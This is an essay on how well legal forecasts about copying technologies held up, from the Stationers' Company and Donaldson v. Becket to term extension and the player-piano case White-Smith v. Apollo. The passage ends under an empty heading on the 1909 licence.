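# How accurately legal scholars and courts predicted the effects of copying technologies

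## Why copyright rulings contain forecasts, and how to score them

Copyright lets authors, and the publishers, studios and record companies that buy rights from them, control the copying of their work. It developed around the printing press, and inventors have since produced a series of cheaper ways to copy: piano rolls, photocopiers, video recorders, file-sharing networks and streaming services. Each led to a legal fight in which people predicted what the technology would do to authors, publishers and the public. Most of those predictions are now old enough to check. They are also relevant today, because courts are deciding whether companies may copy books, pictures and music to train AI systems, and both sides again base their arguments on predictions.

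It matters who made a prediction. A judge has heard both sides but must work from the evidence the parties chose to bring. A legal scholar usually has no client, though many scholars also campaign. A trade association has a stake in the outcome, and its warning to Congress is a bargaining move as well as a prediction. Later writers often quote all of these as "what the experts said", which gives the trade associations too much credit and the scholars too little.

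### What copyright reserves, and what it leaves open

Section 106 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code gives the copyright owner the exclusive rights to reproduce the work, adapt it, distribute copies, perform or display it in public and, for sound recordings, transmit it digitally. The sections that follow limit those rights.

The largest piece is fair use, the rule that some copying is lawful without permission. Section 107 of the U.S. Code tells courts to weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work copied; how much of it the copier took; and the effect of the copying on the work's value or the "potential market" for it. Lawyers call the fourth factor market harm. Its plainest form is substitution, where a copy replaces a sale the owner would otherwise have made. The House committee that wrote the section in 1976 refused to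 define fair use more tightly because it did not want to freeze the doctrine "especially during a period of rapid technological change". It left judges to apply the doctrine to new technologies case by case.

Most copyright owners would rather sue whoever sold the copying machine or runs the network than sue thousands of individual copiers. To do so, they rely on secondary liability, which makes a manufacturer or service provider responsible for infringement by its users. Judges have made most of this law, and they are still changing it. In *Cox v. Sony Music*, music companies sued an internet provider after a monitoring firm notified it of more than 160,000 instances of alleged infringement by its subscribers, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). The Supreme Court ruled for the provider on 25 March 2026.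 According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026), owners must now show that the company induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it, not just that it knew some customers infringed. *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), describes the ruling as upending decades of lower-court decisions.

Congress can also replace the owner's right to refuse with a right to payment, by creating a compulsory licence that lets anyone use a work without permission for a set fee. The American model is the licence for recorded music. Once a composer has allowed one recording of a song, others may record it if they notify the owner and pay a specified royalty. The 1976 House report, which the legal database Counsel Stack reprints, describes this as a compromise on "the most controversial issue of the 1909 act".

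### Where the forecast comes in

The word "potential" in the fourth fair use factor makes judges look ahead. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index*, courts consider whether the copying already displaces sales and whether it could do substantial harm "if it were to become widespread". A judge with one defendant therefore has to predict what would happen if everyone did the same thing. With a new technology, the only evidence comes from its first users, who may behave quite differently from the millions who follow. Justice Stevens built the fair use analysis around the fourth factor in the 1984 Betamax ruling on home video recorders, according to *Reconstructing the Fair Use Doctrine*.

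Judges also make a forecast when they decide whether to grant an injunction, which is an order to stop. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, an owner who wants an injunction must show irreparable injury, meaning harm that money could not later make good. If the owner asks for the order before trial, the judge has to decide whether such injury is likely when the least evidence is available. Granting the order also tends to make the prediction impossible to check, because once a judge shuts a service down, nobody can observe what it would have done.

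When the evidence is missing, some rule has to settle who loses, and that rule works as a forecast about a whole class of cases. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with one such rule in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), about the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The appeals court had presumed that the parody was likely to harm the market for the original because the group sold it for profit. The justices held that this was an error and sent the case back. *Cox* also allocates risk, because the music companies bear the loss if internet providers now do less about infringing customers. A compulsory licence divides the risk by letting the copying go ahead and paying the owner, but somebody still has to predict the right price.

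### Five questions and four verdicts

Predictions are hard to score after the fact, mainly because people rarely state them in a form that could be proved wrong. Five questions make the scoring easier.

1. What exactly did the person claim? Most famous warnings are metaphors. Somewhere under the metaphor there has to be an event that either happened or did not.
2. By when? Senator Hank Brown, opposing a longer copyright term in 1996, calculated that under the bill Gershwin's *Rhapsody in Blue* would stay out of free public use until 2019. Congress passed the extension two years later, and the work entered the public domain on the first day of 2020. Few forecasts come with a date that good.
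3. On what assumption about the law? Anyone who predicted in 2024 how internet providers would treat customers accused of piracy was probably assuming that knowledge alone could make a provider liable. *Cox* removed the assumption, and a miss on that account is a miss about judges and not about the internet.
4. Against what counterfactual? The counterfactual is what would have happened without the technology or the ruling. If record sales fall after a new copying device appears, the fall measures the device's effect only once somebody has estimated what sales would have been without it.
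5. What did people observe? Figures from someone with no stake in the forecast are worth more than the forecaster's own.

A prediction must also be about a specific effect, because claims about owners' income, the supply of new works, public access and later inventions can turn out differently even when they concern the same law. In recommending the bill that Brown opposed, the Senate Judiciary Committee made the first three kinds of claim. It predicted in *Copyright Term Extension Act of 1996* (1996) that twenty more years of copyright would bring owners income from Europe that they would otherwise lose, that this money would encourage and pay for new works, and that owners with time to recoup their costs would transfer old films and music to digital formats, giving the public access to more works.

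Those claims need different evidence. *The Public Domain*, an article in Duke's journal *Judicature*, cites studies showing that when American copyrights had to be renewed after 28 years, 85 percent of owners did not renew. It also cites a Congressional Research Service estimate that about 2 percent of copyrights between 55 and 75 years old keep any commercial value. Given those figures, a longer term could raise income for a small group of owners, as the committee expected, while also extending copyright on many works that earn nothing.

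Predictions about later inventions are the hardest to score, because any loss consists of products that nobody built. In 1998 Congress banned breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. In *What Didn't Happen* (2019), the copyright scholar Peter Jaszi judged the ban inconvenient, expensive and frustrating "but not a measurable drag on innovation", which leaves open the possibility of losses that can't be measured.

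With the five answers in hand, a prediction gets one of four verdicts.

- Borne out: the outcome arrived at roughly the size and time predicted, and for the reason given.
- Half right: the direction was right, but the cause, size or timing was wrong.
- Wrong: the outcome failed to arrive when it should have, or the opposite happened.
- Cannot be tested: no available evidence could tell a good forecast from a bad one.

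The last verdict doesn't reflect on the forecaster's accuracy, because a warning sometimes changes the law before it can be tested. The 1996 bill at first gave old unpublished works ten more years of protection. The Register of Copyrights, scholars and librarians objected that many of these were letters, diaries and photographs that archives were preparing to open in 2003, and the committee removed the provision. Their forecast may have been excellent, but it was never tested. A prediction used to justify a law can also go untested. The House committee argued in 1976 that a broad exemption for non-profit performances could in future "dry up" authors' "incentive to write". Congress removed the broad exemption, so nobody could observe what would have happened had it survived.

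A warning can also prevent the harm it describes by alarming enough people into political action. This is one reason the argument over whether copyright industries always raise false alarms is so hard to settle.

### Perpetual copyright on the instalment plan

Jaszi's best-known forecast is a good one to practise scoring because he later scored it himself. On 20 September 1995 the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the first version of the term extension bill, which added twenty years to existing and future copyrights. The witnesses included the head of the Motion Picture Association, representatives of songwriters, and Jaszi, a law professor at American University. He told the senators that the extension would be "a down payment on perpetual copyright on the installment plan". Congress did not pass that bill, but it enacted the same twenty-year extension in October 1998 as the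 Sonny Bono Copyright Term Extension Act.

The phrase contains both the claim that Congress would keep extending copyright and the claim that the extensions would never stop. Only the first can be scored, because nobody could ever confirm the second.

Jaszi gave no date for the next extension, but one can be inferred from the earlier ones. Brown pointed out in his dissent that in the 1960s, when valuable works from early in the century were about to lose protection, Congress repeatedly extended their copyrights until it could pass a full revision. That revision, the 1976 Act, added 19 years to old copyrights, and Brown noted that it had come 18 years earlier. Jaszi counts nine stopgap bills before the 1976 Act. Adding the 1976 and 1998 Acts makes eleven, which matches the count of extensions in forty years that Lessig (2004) gives in *Free Culture*. Each time, Congress acted before the copyrights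 ran out. The 1998 extension was due to begin running out at the end of 2018, so on that pattern Congress should have passed another by then.

Jaszi assumed that the Constitution, which allows copyright only "for limited Times", would not stop Congress from repeatedly extending existing copyrights. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who took up Jaszi's phrase, argued the opposite before the Supreme Court on behalf of Eric Eldred, who published out-of-copyright books online. Lessig argued that the word "limited" has no practical effect if Congress may extend a term whenever it is about to end. The Court rejected the challenge by seven votes to two in *Eldred v Ashcroft* (2003). The ruling supported Jaszi's assumption and did not bar Congress from adding another twenty years.

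"Down payment" suggests that the 1998 extension would help bring about the next one. Testing that would require knowing what Congress would have done if the 1998 Act had failed. But no further extension came, so the forecast can be scored without knowing this.

Congress did not extend the copyright term. Jaszi records that the Senate finished its last substantive business of 2018 at 4:04 p.m. on 27 December, and that no member of either house had introduced an extension bill in that Congress. Works began entering the public domain again on 1 January 2019. Copyright owners' lobbies had not sought an extension, as Techdirt's *Copyright Maximalists Throw In The Towel On Term Extension* (2018) had reported a year earlier. Techdirt has since covered a bill by Senator Josh Hawley to cut the term to 28 years, with one 28-year renewal.

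Jaszi cheerfully agrees that the verdict is wrong, and his essay explains why. In 1962 Representative Hale Boggs told a House committee that the public gains nothing when copyrights expire, because a ticket to hear Bach costs as much as one to hear a living composer. In 1995 the Clinton administration's patent commissioner made much the same point about the price of Shakespeare. Jaszi admits that he and other opponents of copyright extension also argued mostly about cheap books. Then browsers, search engines, scanners and editing software let ordinary people find old works and make new things out of them, and the public domain began to look like raw material. Eldred lost his lawsuit, but it drew attention. So did books by Lessig and others, and the popular habit of blaming the extension on Mickey Mouse, although by Jaszi's account the music industry had lobbied harder than Disney.

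This is a participant's account, subtitled "An Essay in Speculation". A more ordinary explanation fits the dates about as well. In 1996 the committee's leading argument was that Europe had moved to the author's life plus seventy years and that American copyright owners would lose out unless Congress matched it. By 2018 the terms matched, so lobbyists could no longer point to a longer one in Europe.

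Jaszi's warning may have partly prevented what it predicted, but not enough to change the verdict to "cannot be tested". His phrase contributed to a lawsuit, which contributed to a movement. But he gives most of the credit to the internet, which would have changed how people used old works whatever he had told the Senate.

The committee should be scored too, because it responded directly to the warning about perpetual copyright. It dismissed the warning for three reasons: the Constitution forbade unlimited protection, the international trend was towards a fixed term after the author's death, and the aim was still to provide for the author and at least one generation of heirs. The committee was right about the outcome but wrong about the main obstacle. It called the constitutional limit the "greatest obstacle", but after *Eldred* the Constitution did not bar a further extension, and politics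 prevented one instead. The committee's point about international terms has held up better.

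## Printing and the Stationers' Company, 1557 to 1774

London booksellers believed they held the kind of perpetual copyright that Jaszi warned the Senate about in 1995. For about two centuries they bought, sold and bequeathed the exclusive right to print particular books, and for most of that time no statute set a date for the right to end. In 1774 the House of Lords settled whether the right was perpetual.

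William Caxton brought printing to England in 1476. The English warnings that survive in any detail came from printers and booksellers, who were afraid of other printers. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has guessed that scribes protested against printing itself.

### How the guild worked

The Stationers' Company was the London guild of printers, bookbinders and booksellers. Mary I and her husband Philip gave it a charter in 1557 that confined printing in England to its members and to holders of a royal patent, a personal grant to print a book or class of books such as Bibles, law books or almanacs. Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia describes an exchange in which the Company searched for and confiscated unlicensed books for the crown, and its members got exclusive rights in what they printed.

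A new book needed permission from a licenser, usually a churchman, and from the Company. After a member entered the title in the Company's register, no other member could print the book. The trade called this right a "copy". It did not expire, and a member could leave it to his widow or sell it to a colleague. *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643* (Deazley, 2008) traces the practice of selling copies to 1564, when Luke Harrison sold two to Thomas Marsh. Authors did not normally belong to the Company, so they sold a manuscript once and had no further claim on it.

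Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury, tightened the rules by decree. In 1586 it confined presses to London, apart from one each at Oxford and Cambridge, and in 1637 it limited the trade to about twenty master printers.

The system could change who read an author. According to the historian William St Clair, several printers held the rights to Shakespeare's plays until the 1620s, and people could buy each play cheaply on its own. The publishers of the First Folio then bought most of the rights, and from 1623 nearly all the plays were available only in one large, expensive volume.

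### The Stationers' warning and Milton's reply

Parliament abolished Star Chamber in 1641, and the decree of 1637 lapsed with it. Journeymen opened their own shops, and members stopped entering titles in the register. In April 1643 the Company, which had a stake in the outcome, sent Parliament a warning in the form of a petition, the *Humble Remonstrance*. The catalogue entry for Parker's *To the High Court of Parliament* reproduces a note on a surviving copy that names the writer as Henry Parker, a lawyer who wrote pamphlets for the parliamentary side.

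The Stationers predicted that heresy would spread and that Parliament could not control the press without their help. They said the trade would fall into poverty, "like a feeld overpestered with too much stock", and that poor printers would turn to crime. They also claimed that exclusive rights made books "more plentiful and cheap". If anyone could print anything, they argued, authors would lose the income that supported their studies, and "many pieces of great worth and excellence will be strangled in the womb".

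Parliament cared most about sedition. Its Ordinance of June 1643 restored licensing and registration, and barred others from printing a registered book without the owner's consent. The Stationers had claimed that their help would cure disorder, but this claim failed over the next few years, as unlicensed pamphlets kept appearing throughout the civil war.

The economic forecast is harder to judge, partly because the petition complained of too much printing while predicting that there would be too little. About four thousand titles survive from 1642, compared with fewer than a thousand from 1640. Most of the 1642 titles were short political tracts prompted by the approach of war, so the boom is weak evidence about the learned books the Stationers said they were worried about. The prediction about lost works cannot be tested, because nobody can count books that authors never conceived.

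John Milton replied to the Ordinance in *Areopagitica* (November 1644), which he published without a licence. He attacked the licensing but approved of each man keeping the property in his own copy. He predicted that forbidden books would circulate anyway, and pointed to a royalist newsbook that Londoners could already buy every week. He also thought that able people would refuse the drudgery of reading manuscripts for the government, leaving the job to the ignorant or the corrupt, and that learning would suffer.

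The first prediction proved correct. Milton's own career is some evidence against the second, since by 1651 he was a government secretary and was licensing a newsbook. The third was too strong. Parliament passed a new Licensing Act in 1662, and Newton's *Principia* was published under it in 1687 with Samuel Pepys's permission on the title page. But licensing could still hurt a particular book. In 1668 Pepys paid 24 shillings for a second-hand copy of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which had once cost 8, because the bishops would not allow a new edition.

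### The lapse of 1695 and the Statute of Anne

Shortly before the Licensing Act came up for renewal, the philosopher John Locke wrote a memorandum against it for Edward Clarke, a friend in the Commons. He objected to licensing, but he also wrote at length about editions of Latin authors. He said the Company's monopoly had given English scholars bad, expensive books, while competing Dutch printers exported fine ones. He predicted that open competition would make the classics cheaper and better. He suggested that copyright for living authors might end fifty or seventy years after the author's death or the first printing.

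The reasons the Commons gave the Lords in 1695 for not renewing the Licensing Act were narrower still. The Commons objected that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining them and let the Company hold up imports. The Act had also failed to stop seditious pamphlets, which the ordinary courts could punish without it. It lapsed that year, and the historian Macaulay later noted that these petty complaints had achieved what *Areopagitica* had not.

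The MPs' forecast that ordinary criminal law would be enough proved correct. Ministers kept prosecuting authors and printers for seditious libel, several bills to restore licensing failed, and pre-publication licensing of books never returned. Presses opened in Bristol, Shrewsbury, Exeter and Norwich within about six years of the Act's lapse. In 1724 the printer Samuel Negus listed 75 printing houses in London and 28 elsewhere in England. Locke's forecast is harder to judge, because royal patents for some schoolbooks and almanacs outlived the Act.

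The Company first asked Parliament to restore licensing. When that failed, the booksellers emphasised the interests of authors instead. In a 1707 petition, they warned that learned men would stop writing useful books if pirates could reprint them freely. In another paper, in 1709, the trade explained that suing was no remedy because a bookseller could prove the sale of only a few pirated copies and the pirate usually had no money. Parliament adopted the language of ruin in the opening lines of the Statute of Anne of 1710, complaining that unauthorised printing had brought authors and owners "too often to the Ruin of them and their Families".

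The booksellers wanted their rights in old books restored permanently, but Parliament granted only fixed terms. Books already in print got 21 years of protection from 10 April 1710. New books got 14 years, and another 14 if the author was still alive. Copyright now belonged initially to the author, who could sell it.

By 1710 England had gone fifteen years without licensing or a copyright statute, which makes the period a good test of the petition of 1707. The petition's forecast was half right, since it correctly predicted piracy but authors kept publishing. Daniel Defoe complained that pirates had sold 80,000 cheap copies of one of his poems, but Newton's *Opticks* and Swift's *A Tale of a Tub* both came out in 1704. The booksellers also found a substitute for the law. Johnson (2022), in *The Booksellers' Bill 1774*, traces the origin of the "conger", a group of booksellers who bought one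 another's books and agreed to sell them at a set price, to the lapse of licensing.

### Property for ever: Blackstone, Mansfield and Yates

When the 21 years ran out in 1731, the booksellers asked Parliament for more time but did not get it. The English Court of Chancery kept ordering rivals to stop reprinting old books, as though copyright never expired. Scottish courts applied the statute as written, and Edinburgh printers reprinted English books whose terms had run out.

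The London book trade therefore hired William Blackstone to argue its legal case. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, an online archive of copyright history, he appeared for the plaintiff in *Tonson v. Collins* (1761–62), and Joseph Yates appeared for the defendant. Blackstone argued that authors owned what their minds produced, as they owned anything else they had made. Common law, the body of rules that judges had built up from custom, therefore protected a book for ever, and the Statute of Anne only added penalties. Blackstone, the most famous legal scholar in England, repeated the theory in his *Commentaries*, but he had first argued it for a client, which matters when it is quoted as scholarship.

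The judges never decided *Tonson*, because they came to suspect that the two sides had colluded in bringing the lawsuit. The question came up again in *Millar v. Taylor* (1769), over *The Seasons*, a poem by James Thomson, who had died in 1748. Andrew Millar owned the copy, and Robert Taylor, a printer in Berwick, had reprinted the poem after its statutory term ended. By then Yates was a judge on the court, and Lord Mansfield, who had once represented the booksellers as a barrister, presided.

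Mansfield found for Millar. He based the author's right on fairness, holding that "it is just, that an Author should reap the pecuniary Profits" of the work, and said the right existed before the statute and did not depend on it. Two colleagues agreed, and only Yates dissented. He accepted that authors deserved a reward, but not a perpetual one, and feared that a perpetual monopoly would obstruct the literature it was meant to encourage.

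Mansfield's opinion contains little forecasting, and in practice it mainly affected other people's forecasts. The copyright in *The Seasons* sold for £105 in 1738 and £505 in 1769, although the statutory term had expired by the second sale. The higher price makes sense only if the buyers expected Mansfield's ruling to last longer than the five years it did.

### Camden and the end of perpetual copyright

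Thomas Becket, one of the new owners, got a court order against Alexander Donaldson, an Edinburgh bookseller who had also reprinted the poem. Donaldson appealed to the House of Lords, then the highest court. In February 1774 the peers heard the common law judges' advice before voting.

In a forecast that people still quote, Lord Camden, a former Lord Chancellor and Mansfield's lifelong political opponent, said that perpetual copyright would leave learning "locked up in the hands of the Tonsons and the Lintots", two families of London booksellers. He predicted that they would charge whatever their greed suggested, until the public were as much their slaves as the hack writers they employed. The House of Lords reversed the order against Donaldson, so copyright in published works now ended when the statutory term expired.

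Later writers reported that the judges in *Donaldson v. Becket* had advised the House of Lords, by six to five, that the statute had abolished the common-law right. *Commentary on Donaldson v. Becket (1774)* (Deazley, 2008) shows that the majority had advised the opposite. The error arose because the clerk and then the reporters got Mr Justice Nares's opinion wrong. The peers therefore rejected the judges' advice, though textbooks said for two centuries that they had followed it.

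### The £200,000 that vanished

The day after the decision, the *Morning Chronicle* reported that nearly £200,000 of property was "now reduced to nothing" and that London booksellers were "in a manner ruined". The booksellers were more careful in their own petition to Parliament, which claimed "many thousand pounds". MPs and lawyers who spoke for them put the figure at £100,000 or £200,000. The petition led to a bill that would have given the owners of old copyrights fourteen more years.

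The evidence for the booksellers' claimed loss was weak. The clerk of the trade's auctions testified that booksellers had spent £49,981 there since 1755, but he counted a copyright again each time somebody resold it. Many of the copyrights were also still within the statutory term. Opponents thought that between eight and twenty of the petition's 87 signers owned any copyrights.

The main witness, William Johnston, said he had spent about £11,500 on copyrights. He had transferred them to his son in 1773 for £9,000, and thought they were now worth no more than £500. Johnston had set the £9,000 valuation himself, and two other booksellers had confirmed it without doing their own calculations.

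The booksellers also predicted that old books that were out of print might never appear again, since no printer would risk money on an edition that a rival could undersell. Johnson points out that the rival would face the same printing costs. The Commons passed the bill, but the Lords rejected it by 21 votes to 11, which allowed a proper test of the trade's warning, a rare opportunity. Some owners did lose money, but the prediction that the trade would be ruined was wrong. Johnson finds that the booksellers kept monopoly prices for the rest of the century. The £200,000 figure seems to have been little more accurate.

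Opponents of the bill also made predictions. Edinburgh's booksellers said it would ruin many families in Scotland, but the bill was defeated, so this could not be tested. Others said the London trade would return for another extension when the first ran out, and Jaszi made a similar argument to the Senate 221 years later. Despite the bill's defeat, Parliament still lengthened copyright in 1814, 1842, 1911 and 1995.

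### What happened to prices

Camden's view implied that books would become cheaper once the perpetual right was gone, and St Clair argues in *The Reading Nation in the Romantic Period* that they did. He calls 1710 to 1774 the "high monopoly period", when population and incomes rose but the output of books grew only slightly. Output and readership then grew quickly in the last quarter of the century, and publishers brought out many anthologies, which the owners of old copyrights had previously blocked. The best single piece of evidence for the monopoly is Donaldson's 1764 advertisement for his London shop, reprinted in Primary Sources on Copyright, which offered books at thirty to fifty per cent below the usual London prices.

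Economic historians have looked for the fall in prices and not found it. Fielding and Rogers (2017), in *Monopoly power in the eighteenth-century British book trade*, analysed a new set of book prices and payments to authors and found that the legal changes did not reduce prices. Booksellers' mark-ups did shrink over the century, but gradually and for other reasons. J. E. Elliott, whom Johnson cites, studied auction catalogues and found that the price of second-hand literature barely moved between 1750 and 1790. Johnson's explanation is that the London trade still controlled distribution and advertising, and may eventually have brought the Scots into its cartel.

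The two sides partly measure different things. The 1774 ruling freed only old books from copyright. A data set that pairs prices with payments to authors probably leans towards new books, which stayed in copyright, so it could miss cheap reprints of dead poets. That objection doesn't apply to Elliott's figures. Growth in output after 1774 is weak evidence for St Clair, too, because more people could read and more of them had money. The ruling applied to the whole country at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

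The Copyright Act of 1814 allows a comparison because it lengthened copyright by different amounts. For authors who lived more than 14 years after publication, it extended the term from 28 years to the rest of their lives, if that was longer. For books whose authors had died sooner, it doubled the term from 14 years to 28. Nobody planned this difference, which gave books by dead authors the largest proportional gain.

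*Dead poets' property* (Li, MacGarvie and Moser, 2018) uses the Copyright Act of 1814 to study book prices between 1790 and 1840, comparing changes for books by dead authors with those for other books. The comparison largely cancels out anything that affected all books alike, such as the price of paper during the wars with France. Doubling the length of copyright was associated with a price rise of roughly 50 per cent. A longer term let publishers sell first to readers who would pay a high price and wait longer before bringing out a cheap edition.

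This is much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, and it supports Camden on the direction of the effect. But he was wrong to think that only the legal right kept competitors out. The booksellers lost that right in 1774 but kept their auctions, their shops and their habit of agreeing prices with one another. By 1814 there were probably enough independent reprinters for the end of a copyright to matter.

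### What happened to authors' pay

From 1643 onwards, defenders of strong copyright said that authors would suffer without it. In April 1774 a newspaper correspondent claimed that one author had already had to return £1,000 to a bookseller and that another had accepted £200 instead of £500.

Surviving records of payments to authors do not show a collapse. Fielding and Rogers (2017) studied just over 400 titles in *Copyright Payments in Eighteenth-Century Britain, 1701–1800* and found that payments rose temporarily after the legal changes. They also found that entertainment generally paid better than subjects such as history. The 93 payments to Scottish authors between 1746 and 1800 that the historian Richard Sher compiled also rose, apparently for reasons unconnected with the ruling. Frances Burney got 20 guineas for *Evelina* in 1778, £250 for her second novel and £1,000 for her third in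 1796, but one famous novelist is weak evidence of a general trend.

Longer copyright after 1814 may well have helped authors. In *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship*, MacGarvie and Moser (2015) recorded what eleven publishers paid 105 authors for 207 titles, nearly all novels, between 1800 and 1829. The table gives the median payment per title in pounds at 1800 values. A working man earned about £24 in 1800.

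| Titles | 1800–1814 | 1815–1829 |
|---|---|---|
| All titles | £83.81 | £166.48 |
| Without Walter Scott | £83.00 | £131.60 |
| Titles with a lump sum | £111.91 | £361.73 |
| Titles with a share of profits only | £47.65 | £46.49 |

Scott, whose first novel came out in 1814, accounts for much of the rise, but not all of it. The last two rows differ partly because a publisher who paid a lump sum bought the rights to all future sales, which a longer copyright made more valuable. An author on a profit share earned money only as copies sold, and most novels stopped selling long before the old term ended. Publishers also chose which novels to buy outright. In 1827 Longman declined to buy Anna Bray's next novel because her last had sold badly, and offered to split the profits with her instead.

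MacGarvie and Moser also checked whether younger authors gained more, since a copyright lasting for life is worth most to someone with decades to live. The average lump sum for authors under thirty rose from £85 to £427, but there were only five such titles in each period. The study has no comparison group of authors unaffected by the Act, and the end of the wars and the fashion for novels that Scott started could have raised payments without it. Still, the result fits the price evidence, since publishers who could charge more for longer had a reason to pay more upfront, at least to writers whose books they expected to keep selling.

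The prediction that authors would stop writing if copyright terms were short proved inaccurate. Wordsworth, Coleridge, Keats and Shelley wrote their best poems under such terms, although Wordsworth campaigned in old age for a longer one.

### The press or the law

Donaldson's printers in the 1760s used much the same wooden hand press as the Stationers of 1557. Some of the problems booksellers complained about came from the printing technology. Setting the type for a book was expensive and printing one more sheet was cheap, so a publisher had to print hundreds of copies at once. The average edition in the eighteenth century was about 750 copies, and some editions took twenty years to sell. A publisher with that much money tied up in unsold books would fear a rival edition, whatever the law was.

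The printing press hardly changed in this period, so it cannot explain why the number of printing towns jumped after 1695, or why the same poem cost so much less from an Edinburgh printer than from a London one. Those differences came mainly from rules about who could print what, including the trade's private rules. Donaldson could also charge less because he paid authors nothing for the old books he reprinted and, according to his London competitors, used bad paper.

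Lord Eldon, who was Lord Chancellor for most of the years from 1801 to 1827, refused copyright protection to books he thought harmful. In 1817 a radical publisher got hold of *Wat Tyler*, a revolutionary play that the poet Robert Southey had written in his youth and now wanted to forget. Southey sued to stop its publication, but Eldon turned him down because he considered the play injurious. Other publishers rushed out their own editions and the price collapsed. St Clair estimates that *Wat Tyler* sold two or three times as many copies as all Southey's other works combined. Scandal no doubt helped sales, but so did the low price. Eldon's refusal had unintentionally made the play affordable to the readers he most feared.

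## The player piano and the 1909 compulsory licence

Until the late nineteenth century, a pirated copy of a song was something a musician could read. By 1900 American companies were selling songs as rolls of punched paper, which could play a piano but were unreadable to almost everyone. Copyright law had no provision for them. Congress ended the dispute over the rolls in 1909 by creating the first compulsory licence in federal law.

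### How a roll plays a tune

The player piano began as a cabinet pushed up to an ordinary piano, with mechanical fingers that worked the keys. Makers later built the mechanism into the piano. In both kinds, the operator pumped bellows while a paper roll travelled over a bar with a row of small openings, one for each note. The paper sealed each opening until a punched hole reached it and let air in, and the change of pressure made a pneumatic device sound the note. The hole's position across the paper set the pitch, and its length set how long the note lasted. The operator controlled the expression with levers.

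An arranger usually worked from the printed score, using a ruler to mark on a sheet where each hole should go. A worker cut the holes, the corrected sheet became the pattern for a master, and a machine punched the rolls for sale from that master. The music came from the publisher's sheets, but the lawyers disagreed about whether the roll was a "copy" of them. The statute gave the owner of a musical composition the sole right to print, publish, copy and sell it. Music publishers said this protected the composer's order of notes, however anyone recorded it, while roll makers said it protected only the sheet music and that a roll was a machine part.

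In 1902 the Boston music publisher White-Smith sued the Apollo Company over rolls of two songs by the composer Adam Geibel, "Kentucky Babe" and "Little Cotton Dolly". In *Punched Holes*, Paul (2024) uses the trial record to show how much effort both sides spent on whether a person could read a roll. Leonard McWhood, a university music teacher, testified for the publisher that the holes were a form of notation. The defence asked him to write out a roll in notes. He gave up after twenty minutes, and what he had written was upside down. Ernest Clark, who ran the company that made the rolls, said even he could not place a note accurately without a measuring rule.

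### The warnings of 1906

While the case moved through the courts, Congress started revising the copyright statute. A bill introduced in May 1906 would have given composers exclusive control of any device that reproduced their music "to the ear", and committees of both houses held joint hearings on it that June. Nearly all the predictions came from people with money at stake.

John Philip Sousa, the bandleader and march composer, made the most famous predictions. He complained to the committees that manufacturers were using his work without paying him, and in September he published an article called "The Menace of Mechanical Music". He predicted that amateurs would dwindle until only "the mechanical device and the professional executant" remained, and that composers would stop writing if they got no reward. He also wondered whether mothers would use phonographs instead of singing their babies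 to sleep.

The publishers complained of lost income. Reginald de Koven, who wrote popular operettas, testified in the *White-Smith* case that rolls had reduced sales of his printed arrangements. White-Smith showed that it had paid royalties on 51,335 copies of "Kentucky Babe" and had sold some 30,000 more as quartet arrangements. This proved that the song was valuable, but not that rolls had reduced the company's sales.

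Witnesses for the roll makers said instead that rolls helped composers. George Schleiffarth, a Chicago composer past the peak of his career, thought that any machine that brought his tunes to the public helped him. An executive at Melville Clark, which made Apollo player pianos, said that several composers had offered to pay to have their music put on rolls. Publishers and dealers knew of customers who had bought the sheet music after hearing the roll.

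John J. O'Connell, who represented the player-piano manufacturers, warned at the 1906 hearings that the bill would hand the music-roll business to one company. He meant the Aeolian Company of New York, the biggest maker of mechanical instruments in North America. According to Paul, Aeolian had secretly negotiated contracts that promised publishers 10 per cent on every roll for 35 years. In return, it got the exclusive right to turn their catalogues into rolls, a right that the law did not yet recognise. Aeolian backed White-Smith's lawsuit, hoping that the courts would recognise it. In a history of the licence written for the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960), the Cornell law professor Harry Henn quotes a House committee report that found more than eighty publishers under contract, some of them for every song they owned or might acquire.

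Aeolian stayed away from the hearings, but a young lawyer named Nathan Burkan wrote a pamphlet on its behalf denying the charge. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018) reports that Burkan admitted to the contracts and to $50,000 in legal fees, but said the contracts left out some popular music and all sound recordings. O'Connell said his clients would pay composers if every manufacturer could pay to use the music. Congress enacted roughly that arrangement three years later.

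### *White-Smith v. Apollo*

The Supreme Court ruled for Apollo in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* on 24 February 1908. Day (1908) began by noting that in 1902 Americans were using between 70,000 and 75,000 player pianos, and manufacturers made between 1 million and 1.5 million rolls. These figures were six years old, and the trade was growing fast.

Justice Day adopted an expert witness's definition of a copy of a composition, "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". Rolls did not qualify because even the people who made them could not read them as a pianist reads a score. Day accepted that the makers might be enjoying music "for which they pay no value", but he said that this was a matter for Congress. Since 1888 courts had been ruling that rolls and wax cylinders did not infringe, and Congress had amended the statute several times without overruling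 them, so Day thought it might well have accepted their reading.

Day's opinion contains almost no forecasting. The only consequence he considered was that the publishers' reading would also cover music boxes, phonograph records and mechanical organs, which judges could then suppress by injunction. He predicted nothing about composers or amateur musicians, though his ruling meant that composers would go unpaid until Congress acted.

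Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes concurred because of the earlier decisions, but he thought the result gave copyright too little scope. He wrote that, on principle, anything that mechanically reproduces a composer's arrangement of sounds ought to count as a copy. If the statute was too narrow, Congress should widen it, unless some outside policy consideration stood in the way. The Aeolian contracts raised such a consideration.

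### The licence and its two cents

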